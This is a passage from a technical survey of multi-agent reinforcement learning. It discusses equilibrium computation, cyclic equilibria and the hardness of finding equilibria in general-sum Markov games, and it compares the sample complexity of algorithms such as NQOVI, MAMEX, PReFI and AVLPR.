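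The larger tests used five two-player Atari games and a volleyball game, with the console's memory state as input instead of images and at most 300 steps per episode. The exploiters trained for 10,000 episodes. The table gives their average rewards against each method's best model, so lower is better.

| Game | Best of the four other methods | Nash-DQN | Nash-DQN-Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlimeVolley | −0.03 (PSRO) | 0.20 | −0.02 |
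| Boxing | 27.63 (NFSP) | −74.57 | 36.92 |
| Double Dunk | 2.61 (NFSP) | −0.25 | 1.76 |
| Pong | 3.59 (NFSP) | −1.72 | 0.43 |
| Tennis | 2.87 (FSP) | −0.35 | 1.88 |
| Surround | 1.32 (NFSP) | 1.03 | 1.33 |

Nash-DQN was the hardest to exploit in every game except SlimeVolley, where most methods scored near zero. In Boxing, self-play sometimes produced a policy of hiding in a corner. This may work against an average opponent, but the exploiter soon learned to find the hiding player and win by a large margin.

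The scores do not prove that the policies are close to equilibrium. All six games are symmetric, so an exploiter could earn 0 on average by copying its opponent's policy, and a best response must earn at least that much. A score of −74.57 therefore means that the exploiter was far from a best response, and the policy's real exploitability could be well above zero. Ding and colleagues partly addressed this by training exploiters for 50,000 episodes in five of the games, and the policies remained hard to exploit in all but Double Dunk.

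The results also do not show a benefit from the exploiter during training. Nash-DQN-Exploiter did worse than plain Nash-DQN in all five Atari games, and worse than NFSP in Boxing. The advantage over the older methods seems to come mostly from solving stage games. The Atari results don't contradict the theory, because there the exploiter directs exploration together with an optimistic main player, which Nash-DQN-Exploiter lacks.

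A chapter of *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the same two algorithms and the same six games. Computation is less of a problem for these algorithms than for GOLF_with_Exploiter, but Ding and colleagues still list it as a limitation because the algorithms solve a matrix game for every action they choose and every transition in a training batch.

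## General-sum games with features of the joint action

In a two-player zero-sum game, all Nash equilibria have the same value, so backward induction gives a unique value at each state. In games with more players or partly shared interests, different equilibria can have different values. Features of the joint action can still represent every player's action-values in a linear game, and regression with a bonus still works. The difficulty arises between regressions, when the algorithm turns the players' estimated payoffs into a value for the next state.

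### Equilibria with different values

Consider a two-step game. At step 1, only player 1 acts, choosing to stop or continue. Stopping pays 1.5 to player 1 and nothing to player 2. At step 2, each player picks one of two actions. If both pick the first, player 1 receives 2 and player 2 receives 1. If both pick the second, player 1 receives 1 and player 2 receives 2. Otherwise, both receive nothing.

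The stage game at step 2 has three Nash equilibria: both players choose the first action, both choose the second, or both randomise and each expect 2/3. If backward induction uses the first equilibrium, player 1 continues and the game is worth 2 to player 1 and 1 to player 2. If it uses either of the others, player 1 stops and the values are 1.5 and 0. All three choices give equilibria of the whole game, so the regression targets at step 1 depend on which equilibrium is used at step 2, and the payoffs do not determine that.

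Estimation errors can determine which equilibrium is selected. At step 2, equilibria tie for the largest total payoff, so under a rule that selects the equilibrium with the largest total, an error of 0.01 in one entry determines whether player 1's value there is about 2 or about 1. In a zero-sum game, the same error would change the value by at most 0.01.

GOLF_with_Exploiter relies on searching for a single function Q*, which also fails in general-sum games. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent RL* that each player has a separate value function and that no single optimal one determines equilibrium play.

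Computing a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game is PPAD-hard, even with two players and known payoffs. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm, and an efficient algorithm for any PPAD-hard problem would solve them all. A Markov game with one state and one step is a matrix game, so computing Nash equilibria in Markov games is also PPAD-hard, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes.

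Nash equilibria are also statistically hard to find when there are many players. Lower bounds for matrix games with two actions per player show that finding even a roughly approximate Nash equilibrium can take a number of payoff queries exponential in the number of players, regardless of computing power. Coarse correlated equilibria (CCEs) avoid both problems in matrix games, because the average play of players who each run a no-regret learning algorithm approaches a CCE.

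### Finite and infinite horizons

In a game with H steps, backward induction stops after H sweeps, whichever equilibria it selects. In an infinite-horizon discounted game, value iteration repeats the same sweep until the values converge. Shapley's contraction argument guarantees convergence in zero-sum games, but not in general-sum games.

*Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005) gives a counterexample with two states, a discount factor of 3/4 and only one player moving in each state.

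| State | Action | Player 1 receives | Player 2 receives | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (player 1 moves) | keep | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 (player 1 moves) | send | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 (player 2 moves) | keep | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 (player 2 moves) | send | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Player 2 prefers to match player 1's action (send or keep), while player 1 prefers to do the opposite of player 2's, so no deterministic stationary policy is an equilibrium. In the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 sends with probability 5/12.

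In this equilibrium, both actions have value 4 for the player who moves, so the action-values do not determine the probabilities 2/3 and 5/12. If the two zeros in player 2's column become 1/4, every equilibrium action-value stays the same, but player 1 sends with probability 1/2. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that every game of this type has a counterpart with the same equilibrium action-values but different equilibrium probabilities. An algorithm that derives its policy from the action-values alone therefore cannot find the stationary equilibrium in both games.

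Starting from zero, value iteration on the original game does not converge and ends up repeating five policies in order: both players keep, both keep again, only player 1 sends, both send, only player 2 sends. This is not a problem with a finite horizon, where the best action may depend on how many steps remain. The cycle can also be useful with an infinite horizon. If the players repeat the five policies in reverse order forever, neither can gain by deviating, which Zinkevich and colleagues call a cyclic equilibrium.

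Further experiments used random games with the same discount factor. When the players took turns, value iteration reached a cycle of at most 100 policies in 99.99% of the games. When both players moved at once, in 26% of the largest games with three actions per player, none of eight selection rules led to a stationary equilibrium. Selecting the correlated equilibrium with the largest total payoff led to a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time.

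Replacing Nash equilibria with CCEs does not make stationary equilibria easier to find. In *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) proved that computing an approximate stationary CCE is PPAD-hard in two-player turn-based games with a constant discount factor and constant accuracy. The result is unconditional if the equilibrium must hold from every state, but if it must hold only from the initial distribution, the proof assumes a conjecture that PPAD problems are hard to solve even approximately.

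The proof is simpler for turn-based games because only one player acts in each state, so a mediator has nothing to correlate and every Markov CCE is a Nash equilibrium. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* shows that the problem stays PPAD-complete in games where correlation is possible because both players affect the rewards in every state, even if only one controls the transitions and each has two actions.

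Policies that depend on the step avoid this hardness. Daskalakis and colleagues truncate the discounted game after log(1/ε)/(1 − γ) steps, which changes values by only about ε on a scale from −1 to 1. For γ = 3/4 and ε = 0.01, that is 19 steps. Backward induction with a CCE in every stage game then takes polynomial time. Another way to avoid the hardness is to change the equilibrium notion. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) uses risk-averse quantal response equilibria, which make value iteration a contraction again under certain conditions.

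### Optimistic Nash Q-learning with linear features

Hu and Wellman introduced Nash Q-learning for discounted games in 2003. It extends minimax-Q by replacing the value of a zero-sum stage game with the players' payoffs in a Nash equilibrium. Their convergence proof relies on the strong assumption that either every stage game has an equilibrium that gives every player the highest possible payoff, or every stage game has an equilibrium in which deviations by the others can only benefit a player.

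Cisneros-Velarde and Koyejo (2023), in *Finite-sample Guarantees for Nash Q-learning with Linear Function Approximation*, dropped this assumption by bounding regret in episodic games instead of proving convergence. They define regret as the sum, over K episodes, of the most that any player could have gained in each episode by switching to a best response against the others' policies. The algorithm may therefore jump between equilibria from one episode to the next without adding much regret, as long as each joint policy is close to some equilibrium.

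The game is linear in known features of the joint action, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. Before each episode, the algorithm, NQOVI (Nash Q-learning with optimistic value iteration), works backwards through the steps, as OMNI-VI does. At each step it runs one ridge regression per player, and all players share the matrix Λ and the bonus, again with β ≈ dH. An oracle then returns a Nash equilibrium of the stage game with these estimates as payoffs, and each player's expected payoff at that equilibrium is the value used in the regression for the preceding step.

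Like OMNI-VI, NQOVI keeps one optimistic estimate per player. In OMNI-VI, player 2's optimistic estimate is −Q⁻, the negative of the lower estimate, because player 2's payoff is the negative of player 1's. In both algorithms, each player's estimate is an upper bound on what that player could get by a best response. NQOVI has no pessimistic estimate for each player, so it cannot identify which of its policies is closest to equilibrium. Its guarantee applies to the average over the episodes.

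The regret bound is √(d³H⁵K), so about d³H⁵/ε² episodes are enough for an average gap of ε. This is H times as many as for the one-player algorithm LSVI-UCB, and the number of players appears only in a logarithm. The extra factor of H looks like an artefact of the proof, which obtains √(d³H⁴K) + √(d²H⁵K) and then rounds it up. If d is at least H, the first term dominates and the bound is the same as for LSVI-UCB. The second term comes from random errors in an upper bound that the proof allows to reach about dH², although the difference being bounded is never larger than H. Capping the upper bound at H should remove this term.

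### What the oracle hides

The bound counts only samples, not the oracle's running time. Like OMNI-VI, the algorithm solves a stage game for nearly every stored transition in every episode, but here each game requires finding a general-sum Nash equilibrium, which is PPAD-hard.

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* also criticises the oracle's instability. In a game where two players each earn 1 if both choose the first action, α if both choose the second and 0 otherwise, common selection rules choose the first action when α < 1 and the second when α > 1. If α is close to 1, a tiny estimation error can change the policy completely. The equilibrium payoff hardly changes, but two players who trained separately and whose estimates of α fell on different sides of 1 would earn nothing together.

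This instability also affects the regret proof, which again needs a finite net of value functions. Cisneros-Velarde and Koyejo build the net for one player's estimate while holding the other players' strategies fixed. But the oracle computes those strategies from the same data, and they can jump when the estimates change slightly. Xie and colleagues' counterexample for OMNI-VI also applies here, because each of its two stage games has only one CCE, which is also its only Nash equilibrium.

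Rounding the estimates before calling the oracle, as OMNI-VI does, should also fix this proof. Because all m players share Λ, the logarithm of the number of possible strategies would grow from about d² to about d² + md, so the bound would keep its form as long as there are no more players than features.

### Correlated equilibria in the stage games

Cisneros-Velarde and Koyejo note that only two lemmas in their proof use the equilibrium property. As in the proof for OMNI-VI, both lemmas need only the CCE inequality. A CCE oracle therefore gives the same regret bound, so a linear program can replace the Nash computation. The program can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table, which lists every joint action.

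A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) gives a weaker guarantee than a Nash equilibrium, because a player may still gain by deviating after hearing a recommendation. A correlated equilibrium (CE) in every stage game rules out such gains. The same induction works for CE, with deviations that replace each recommended action by another, and computing a CE takes a somewhat larger linear program. With either CCE or CE, the players need shared randomness even after training.

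Some researchers see a serious drawback in correlated policies. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* argues that such a policy guarantees an individual player nothing unless every other player also follows the mediator.

### Low-rank games with learned features

In a linear game the learner knows the feature map φ. Ni, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Learning for General-sum Low-rank Markov Games*, assume only that the transition probabilities have the form φ(s, a)ᵀw(s′) and that the learner has a class Φ of candidates for φ and a class Ψ of candidates for w. The learner has to find φ and w while it explores.

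Their model-based algorithm collects new transitions in every round by following the latest policy up to some step and then having the players draw a joint action uniformly at random. It fits φ and w by maximum likelihood and computes a bonus from the fitted features. An oracle then finds a Nash equilibrium, CE or CCE of the fitted game with the bonus added to the rewards. The algorithm evaluates the resulting policy twice in the fitted game, once with the bonus added and once with it subtracted. The difference between the two values bounds the policy's distance to equilibrium up to a small correction, and the algorithm returns the policy with the smallest bound.

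With N joint actions, the algorithm needs about

H⁶d⁴N² log(|Φ||Ψ|)/ε²

episodes. For known features, the number of joint actions does not appear in the bound at all, and a game with very many joint actions can still have a small d. When the features are unknown, N matters even if d is small, because a uniformly random joint action matches any particular one with probability only 1/N. Ni and colleagues also give a model-free version that needs no class Ψ. It works in games whose observations each belong to one of a few hidden situations, and its bound contains N³.

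To avoid exponential growth in the number of players, Ni and colleagues consider games in which at most L neighbouring players can directly affect each player's local state. For m players with A actions each, about m⁴H⁶d^(2(L+1)²)A^(2(L+1))/ε² episodes are enough, up to logarithmic factors. With ten players, five actions and L = 2, the factor for the actions is 5⁶ = 15,625, whereas N², the square of the number of joint actions, is about 10¹⁴. But d is raised to the power 18, so the bound is useful only if each player has very few neighbours and very few features.

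### Optimising over policies instead of values

MAMEX (Multi-Agent Maximize-to-Explore), an algorithm by Xiong, Liu and colleagues, treats the whole Markov game as one large matrix game in which a player's actions are complete policies, which avoids choosing equilibria inside the Bellman recursion. In each round it computes an optimistic payoff for every player and every joint policy π by finding the value function, or the model of the game, that maximises the predicted payoff of π minus a penalty for fitting the data badly. An oracle then finds a Nash equilibrium, a CE or a CCE of the matrix game with these payoffs, and the players use it to collect more data.

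Each payoff comes from a single unconstrained maximisation, unlike the search in GOLF_with_Exploiter. The analysis uses the multi-agent decoupling coefficient, which extends the coefficient from the posterior-sampling algorithm for zero-sum games. It is small if a function that fits the earlier data well also predicts well under the next policy, as in games with a low Bellman eluder dimension or a low witness rank. When it is small, the regret grows more slowly than K for all three equilibrium notions. Xiong and colleagues believe that theirs is the first model-free algorithm to learn all three equilibria of general-sum games with general function classes.

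Xiong and colleagues describe MAMEX as easier to implement than earlier methods. This is true of its single maximisation, but its matrix game needs a payoff for every combination of policies, and each player has about 10²⁸ policies even in Ding and colleagues' small random game. A smaller class of policies makes the game manageable, but then the guarantee covers only deviations within that class.

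### The decision-estimation coefficient

The bounds so far are upper bounds for particular algorithms. Foster, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making*, ask how many episodes any algorithm needs. They extend the decision-estimation coefficient, which answers this question for one player up to the cost of estimating the model. Let 𝓜 be the class of games that the learner considers possible, and let h_M(π) be the sum of what the players could gain by deviating from π in game M. For a reference game M̄, the coefficient at scale ε is

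min over p, q of max over M of { E_p[h_M(π)] : E_q[D²(M(π), M̄(π))] ≤ ε² },

where D is the Hellinger distance between the distributions of what the learner would observe. The learner explores with policies drawn from q and then outputs one drawn from p. An adversary picks the worst game M that exploration can hardly distinguish from M̄. The coefficient of the class takes the worst reference game, including mixtures of games in the class.

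After T episodes, the best algorithm's distance to equilibrium is at most about the coefficient at scale √(log|𝓜|/T). No algorithm can do better than the coefficient at a smaller scale ε, where the coefficient is about ε²mT for m players.

In two-player matrix games with A₁ and A₂ actions, the coefficient for CCEs is about ε√(A₁ + A₂). This gives an upper bound of (A₁ + A₂) log|𝓜|/ε² episodes and a lower bound of (A₁ + A₂)/ε. With ten actions each and ε = 0.1, the bounds are 200,000 and 200 episodes, ignoring constants and taking log|𝓜| as A₁A₂. A more refined argument shows that the correct number is about (A₁ + A₂)/ε², which is 2,000 here.

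The gap between 1/ε and 1/ε² does not exist for one player, and no coefficient that depends only on expected rewards and Hellinger distances can close it. Foster and colleagues construct two families of zero-sum games with identical expected rewards and identical Hellinger distances between corresponding pairs of games. Any such coefficient is therefore the same for both families, but one family needs only about 1/ε episodes and the other about 1/ε².

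A learner in a game never observes the quantity it wants to minimise, because it sees the rewards of the policies it plays but not what a deviating player would have earned. Foster and colleagues show that learning an equilibrium is statistically equivalent to a one-player problem with hidden rewards, and that any such problem can be written as a two-player zero-sum game.

The number of players affects the bound mainly through log|𝓜|. For matrix games with m players and A actions each, log|𝓜| is about Aᵐ because the learner must estimate a payoff for every joint action. The coefficient grows only polynomially in m and A. For CEs and CCEs, Foster and colleagues replace log|𝓜| with the logarithm of the number of deviations available to one player, which reduces the number of episodes for matrix games to A/ε² times a polynomial in m.

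The drawback is that the coefficient must then cover all mixtures of games in the class. This loses nothing for matrix games, since a mixture of two matrix games is another matrix game, but a mixture of two Markov games is generally not a Markov game, because a player can learn from early transitions which of the two is being played. Foster and colleagues therefore do not expect this method to give tight bounds for Markov games.

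### The cost of joint actions

Take a game with 100 states and ten players with five actions each. A table with one feature for every state and joint action has

100 · 5¹⁰ = 976,562,500

dimensions. With H = 10 and ε = 1, the bound for NQOVI is about 10³² episodes, because it contains d³. Cisneros-Velarde and Koyejo compare their bound with a tabular algorithm by Liu and colleagues, which needs about H⁴S²N/ε² episodes for S states and N joint actions. That is still about 10¹⁵ here, or 31 years of play at a million episodes per second. The stage games are large too. The linear program for a CCE has 9,765,625 variables in each state, although it needs only 50 constraints on deviations.

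The number of features of the joint action need not grow exponentially with the number of players. Suppose the rewards are averages of terms that each depend on the state and one player's action, and that at each step the action of one randomly chosen player alone determines the next state. The transition law is then an average of ten laws, one per player, and 10 · 100 · 5 = 5,000 features represent the game exactly. With these features d³H⁵ is about 10¹⁶, more than the tabular bound, but the tabular bound grows fivefold with each additional player and is larger from twelve players on.

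Most games have no such structure. In any game, features of a single player's own action need only 100 · 5 = 500 dimensions, but the action-values they describe depend on how the other nine players behave.

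## One function class per player

With features of their own actions only, each player estimates a marginal action-value, which averages over what the other players do. Given the others' policies π₋ᵢ and a value function V for the next step, player i's marginal action-value is

Qₕ,ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = E[rₕ,ᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) + V(s′)], with a₋ᵢ drawn from π₋ᵢ(· | s) and s′ from Pₕ(· | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

In the two-step example, if player 2 chooses the first action with probability q at step 1, player 1's marginal action-values at that step are q/2 and (1 − q)/2, so both change with q.

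Practitioners often ignore this problem. In independent PPO, each player runs proximal policy optimization, a standard one-player method, and treats the others as part of the environment. Cui and colleagues found the good empirical results of independent PPO surprising, because its estimates do not reflect changes in the other players' policies. They asked whether any algorithm with per-player features could avoid the curse of multiagency, the exponential growth of the sample complexity with the number of players. They found one in 2023, and Wang, Liu and colleagues independently found one at almost the same time, in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (2023).

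### Independent linear Markov games

In an independent linear Markov game, each player i has a known feature map φᵢ(s, aᵢ) with dᵢ entries. For every bounded V, and for all policies π₋ᵢ in a given class, there is a vector θ with

Qₕ,ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = φᵢ(s, aᵢ)ᵀθ.

The vector θ may depend on π₋ᵢ and V but not on the state or the action, so once the other players fix their policies, player i faces a linear one-player problem of the kind that LSVI-UCB solves. The complexity of the game is measured by d, the largest of the dᵢ.

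Cui and colleagues also allow the features to be slightly wrong. If the best linear fit to data from one policy has a total average error over the steps of at most ν when the players follow any other policy, their algorithm still finds an equilibrium, but with an accuracy of ε + 4ν instead of ε.

In a tabular game, player i needs one feature for each pair of a state and one of its own actions, so dᵢ = S·Aᵢ, which is 500 in the ten-player game of the previous section. If a designer can sort the states into Z groups with similar rewards and transitions, Z·Aᵢ features are enough, and ν depends on how much the states in a group differ.

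Congestion games show that d can also be much smaller than the number of actions. These games have one state and one step. Each player chooses a set of facilities, such as the roads on a route, and each facility pays its users an amount that depends on how many there are. Player i's feature vector has one entry per facility, which is 1 if the player uses it and 0 if not. The weight of a facility is what player i can expect to earn there, given how the others choose. For example, if a road pays 0.3 to a single user and 0.1 to each of two, and the only other player takes it with probability 1/4, its weight is 3/4 × 0.3 + 1/4 × 0.1 = 0.25. With ten facilities, a player may have up to 1,024 sets to choose from but only ten weights to learn. (Congestion games also have Nash equilibria that are easier to learn than in general games, because they have a potential function, the subject of the next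 section.)

### V-learning and its history-dependent policies

V-learning already avoided estimating values for joint actions in tabular games. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* introduced it for two players, and later papers extended it to general-sum games. At each state and step, every player runs a separate bandit algorithm over its own actions. The algorithm receives only the loss of the action it chose. It must have low regret against the best fixed action even if an adversary changes the losses over time, because the losses depend on the other players' changing policies. The loss is 1 − (r + V̄ₕ₊₁(s′))/H, where V̄ₕ₊₁ is an optimistic estimate of the next state's value. Players store only these state values, hence the name, and update a state's value slightly after each visit.

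If every player has low regret at a state, their average play there is close to a CCE of the stage game. Cui and colleagues list the sample complexity of V-learning as H⁵SA/ε² episodes, where A is the largest number of actions any player has. With 100 states, five actions, H = 10 and ε = 1, this is 5 × 10⁷ episodes for any number of players, while the tabular algorithm for joint actions needs about 10¹⁵ with ten players.

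The drawback is that the output policy is complicated. The stored value of a state is a weighted average over earlier visits, when the players had different policies. To achieve this value, the players must use shared randomness to draw one of these visits and play as they did then. At the next state they draw again, but only from visits before the one just drawn. Their actions at step h therefore depend on the draws at earlier steps, so the policy is not Markov. Daskalakis and colleagues gave the first algorithm that learns a Markov CCE of a tabular game without the curse of multiagents, but its sample complexity grows as 1/ε³.

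V-learning does not extend directly to large state spaces because it runs a separate bandit algorithm for each state, which learns almost nothing if the players hardly ever see the same state twice. Wang and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how to generalise its small value updates to function classes. In a table, each visit changes the value of one state, whereas a regression would combine visits to many states, made while the other players were following different policies.

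### Policy replay

Most learning algorithms, including LSVI-UCB and OMNI-VI, keep all the data they collect. When an algorithm estimates marginal action-values, old data become misleading once the other players change their policies.

Policy replay instead stores the policies and uses them to collect fresh data in each round. To learn about step h, the players follow an old policy for the first h − 1 steps, and at step h the other players switch to their current policies. Player i therefore learns about play against the others' current policies in the states that the old policies reach.

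Both parts matter in the two-step example. If the current policies never match at step 1, the game always moves to Z, and the players get no data about M. Replaying an earlier policy that sometimes matched takes them back to M, where player 2 then acts as it does now. The next-step values also stay fixed while the players collect a dataset, so the regression targets no longer change during the fit. However, the players must play many more episodes because they never reuse a dataset.

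### PReFI

Cui and colleagues' algorithm, PReFI (Policy Replay with Full Information), keeps a policy cover, which is a list of earlier joint policies and how often to replay each. In each round, it works backwards from step H to step 1 and updates the players' policies T times at each step. One update for player i consists of the following steps.

1. The players collect a fresh dataset of N episodes or fewer. In each episode, they follow a randomly chosen policy from the cover up to step h, where player i still follows the old policy but the others use their current ones.
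2. Player i fits r + V̄ₕ₊₁(s′) to the features φᵢ by least squares, adds a bonus β√(φᵢᵀΣ⁻¹φᵢ), where Σ plays the role of Λ in LSVI-UCB, and clips the result.
3. In each state, player i gives more probability to actions with higher estimates, using the exponential weights algorithm.

The regression gives an estimate for every action, so the third step needs only a no-regret algorithm for full information, one that sees the losses of all actions. V-learning needs a bandit algorithm because it observes a single action against opponents who keep changing. PReFI can avoid this because one learner controls everybody, so it can hold the other players still and sample their behaviour as often as necessary. (If some players are outside the learner's control, the problem can become exponentially hard, as a later section explains.)

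After T updates, the policy for step h is the average of T product policies. To play it, the players use a shared random seed to pick one of the T policies and then randomise independently. The value for the previous step is the average of the optimistic estimates plus H√(log A/T) to account for the regret. As in OMNI-VI, this value is an upper bound on what the player could get from a best response.

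Each round ends by updating the cover. The players run their new policy repeatedly, and each player adds up φᵢᵀΣ⁻¹φᵢ for each step, which measures how much the visits would add to that player's data. When one of these sums passes a threshold, PReFI adds the policy to the cover and starts a new round. Such a policy contributes substantially to some player's data matrix at some step. By the determinant argument that bounds the bonuses in linear games, this can happen only about d times for each player and step, so there are at most about mHd rounds.

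PReFI also computes pessimistic values and outputs the policy with the smallest difference between the two estimates. The total number of episodes is

m⁴H¹⁰d⁴/ε⁴,

with the number of actions only in a logarithm. The rate 1/ε⁴ arises because both T and N grow as 1/ε², and every one of the T updates needs its own dataset. To learn a correlated equilibrium instead of a CCE, PReFI uses a stronger no-regret algorithm and needs A times as many episodes.

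The players can run PReFI almost independently. Each observes the state and its own actions and rewards, and needs only its own features. They share random seeds and exchange a few bits per round to agree on when to update the cover.

### AVLPR

Wang and colleagues begin with a general scheme, V-learning with policy replay (VLPR), and specify what it requires of any function class. In round t, the scheme replays a uniform mixture of all earlier policies and works backwards through the steps, using one subroutine to find an approximate CCE at each step and another to estimate its value. Both subroutines must come with a bound Gᵢ(s) on the error for each player and state, and this bound must satisfy three conditions.

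- At every state, no player can gain more than Gᵢ(s) by changing its action at this step, given the estimated values for the next step.
- The estimated value of a state exceeds its correct value, given the next-step estimates, by between Gᵢ(s) and 2Gᵢ(s), apart from clipping.
- The average of Gᵢ over the states that each new policy visits adds up to at most √(LT) over T rounds, where L measures the complexity of the problem.

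The first two conditions ensure that the estimates are upper bounds on best-response values and that each policy's distance from a CCE is at most twice the sum of the errors along its path. With the third condition, the average distance is about √(H²L/T), so about H²L/ε² rounds are enough to reduce it to ε.

In VLPR, round t needs about t fresh episodes for each step and player, so the total number of episodes grows with T² and hence with 1/ε⁴. The accelerated version, AVLPR, learns a new policy only when the data have grown enough, for example when the number of visits to some state has doubled. A fourth condition requires that the error bound grow by at most a constant factor between updates. AVLPR therefore learns a new policy only about log T times, which reduces the total to a multiple of 1/ε².

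With linear features, ridge regression meets the second condition, but the first is harder to meet. Running a separate linear bandit algorithm in every state would control the regret, but the resulting policies could fall outside the class for which the features are accurate. Contextual bandit algorithms, which apply one rule to a stream of random states, bound the regret only on average over these states. This is not enough for a CCE, because a deviating player may steer the game towards states that are rare in the data.

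Wang and colleagues solve this by having player i choose uniformly random actions at step h while the others follow their current policies, which gives data on all of player i's actions. Player i then adds random noise to the accumulated estimates and takes the action with the best noisy estimate, a method called follow the perturbed leader. Because the estimates are linear, one sequence of weight vectors controls the regret in all states at once.

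AVLPR finds a Markov CCE after d⁴H⁶m²A⁵/ε² episodes. Its rate in ε is better than PReFI's, but uniform exploration adds a factor of A⁵ to the bound. With ten players, H = 10 and ε = 1, AVLPR's bound is smaller than PReFI's if each player has up to 15 actions, and larger if they have more.

### Why linearity cannot hold against every policy

The features have to represent marginal action-values only when the other players' policies come from a given class. This restriction is necessary. For example, suppose a game has two identical copies of state M, x and y, and player 1's features are the same in both. If player 2 chooses the first action in x and the second in y, player 1's first action is worth 1 in x and 0 in y. No function of player 1's features can represent both values. Joint-action features avoid this problem because they include player 2's action.

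Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the features of player i are accurate for all Markov policies of the others and all value functions V. Take a state s* in which the other players' actions can affect the next state, and two policies for them that differ only at s*. Let V be 1 at some state s′ and 0 elsewhere. Leaving rewards aside, the marginal action-value is then the probability of moving to s′, and the two policies give two weight vectors θ¹ and θ². At every state s other than s*, the other players behave in the same way under both policies, so

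φᵢ(s, aᵢ)ᵀ(θ¹ − θ²) = 0 for every action aᵢ.

For a suitable choice of s′, aᵢ and the two policies, the probabilities at s* differ, so φᵢ(s*, aᵢ)ᵀ(θ¹ − θ²) is not zero. The vector φᵢ(s*, aᵢ) therefore cannot be a linear combination of the features of other states. Each state like s* adds a dimension to the span of player i's features, so player i can have at most d such states, and all m players together at most md.

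In the remaining states, the players' actions do not affect the next state. The same argument with V = 0 shows that the other players can affect player i's reward in at most d states. Wang and colleagues call such a game "essentially tabular". With ten players and ten features each, the players could interact in at most 100 states, however many the game has. The argument needs at least two players, so it does not apply to one-player linear problems, which can have any number of non-trivial states.

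The algorithms avoid this result by using policies that depend on the state only through the features, which are the same for x and y. Wang and colleagues require linearity only against linear argmax policies, which choose the action with the largest φᵢ(s, aᵢ)ᵀw for some weight vector w. With one player, this condition is strictly weaker than assuming linear rewards and transitions but stronger than completeness for linear functions.

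Cui and colleagues require linearity against the policies that PReFI itself computes. With exponential weights, the probability of an action is proportional to

exp(η Σₖ clip[φᵢᵀθₖ + β√(φᵢᵀΣ⁻¹φᵢ)]),

which depends on a matrix and a separate vector θₖ for each update. As Wang and colleagues point out, this class is more complex than theirs, and the formula reduces to a linear argmax policy if one removes the clipping and the bonus and lets η go to infinity. It is also hard to check the condition before running the algorithm. If the features come from grouping similar states, though, the condition takes care of itself, because any policy that PReFI computes treats the states in a group alike.

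It is unclear how many large games satisfy either condition. Cui and colleagues prove that theirs holds for congestion games and for two kinds of tabular game, with and without grouped states.

### The bandit problem behind the bounds

Dai, Cui and Du (2024), in *Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation*, combined the better parts of the two bounds. Their algorithm, a version of AVLPR without uniform exploration, needs m⁴d⁵H⁶/ε² episodes, and the numbers of actions and states appear only in logarithms.

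At each step of AVLPR, player i faces an adversarial contextual linear bandit. A random state arrives, player i chooses an action, and the loss is linear in the features, but the weights change because the other players are also learning. AVLPR needs an error bound Gᵢ(s) that is a fixed number, so it needs a bandit algorithm whose regret is small with high probability. Dai and colleagues describe finding one as an open problem. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem with uniform exploration, which introduces a factor of A⁵, and Cui and colleagues did so by holding the policies fixed for many episodes, which leads to the rate 1/ε⁴.

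Dai and colleagues relax the requirement by allowing the error bound to be random, as long as it is valid with high probability and small on average. The algorithm runs the CCE subroutine several times and, for each state, keeps the run with the smallest total error bound over the players. By Markov's inequality, a single run has at least an even chance of a total below twice the average. The chance that 20 runs all miss this threshold is therefore at most 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. All players must use the same run at a given state, because each player's guarantee holds only against the opponents' policies from the same run.

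They still need a valid error bound, and they use the action-dependent bonus to get one. In each of K rounds, player i estimates the weights from a single observation, so the estimates are very noisy. To obtain the right rate, the algorithm must use little regularisation, and the error for an action with little data can then be as large as K. Freedman's inequality, the standard tool here, bounds the sum of the errors over K rounds by a term for their variance plus a term for the largest possible error. If the largest error is of order K, the bound on the average error per round does not shrink as K grows.

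The solution is to use a separate limit W(s, a) on the error for each action, and to include W(s, a)/K in that action's bonus in each round. Over K rounds these bonuses add up to W(s, a), enough to cover the worst error for whichever action turns out to be best. This weakens the player's guarantee by the average of W(s, a) over the actions it takes itself. Actions with a very large W have little data, and the players' own policies rarely choose them. For instance, if K is 10,000 and an action with W = 10,000 comes up in one round out of 100, it adds 0.01 to the average bonus per round instead of 1.

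The algorithm also shifts its estimates so they are never far below zero, because exponential weights can fail on large negative losses. Dai and colleagues took this technique from earlier work on one-player problems with changing losses.

Van Erven, Mayo and Olkhovskaya (2025) have since given a polynomial-time algorithm for the bandit problem with adversarial losses and randomly drawn action sets, in *An Improved Algorithm for Adversarial Linear Contextual Bandits via Reduction*. Its regret over T rounds is about d²√T, regardless of the number of actions, and it doesn't need to know in advance how the contexts are generated. This bound covers the whole sequence of contexts, but AVLPR needs one that holds at every state and with high probability. It is unclear whether anyone has proved a high-probability bound since 2024.

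### A simulator that can return to earlier states

The sample complexity falls considerably if the players have a simulator that can restart from any state they have already visited, as a video game can from a saved position. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2024) assume such a simulator in *RL in Markov Games with Independent Function Approximation* and call this local access.

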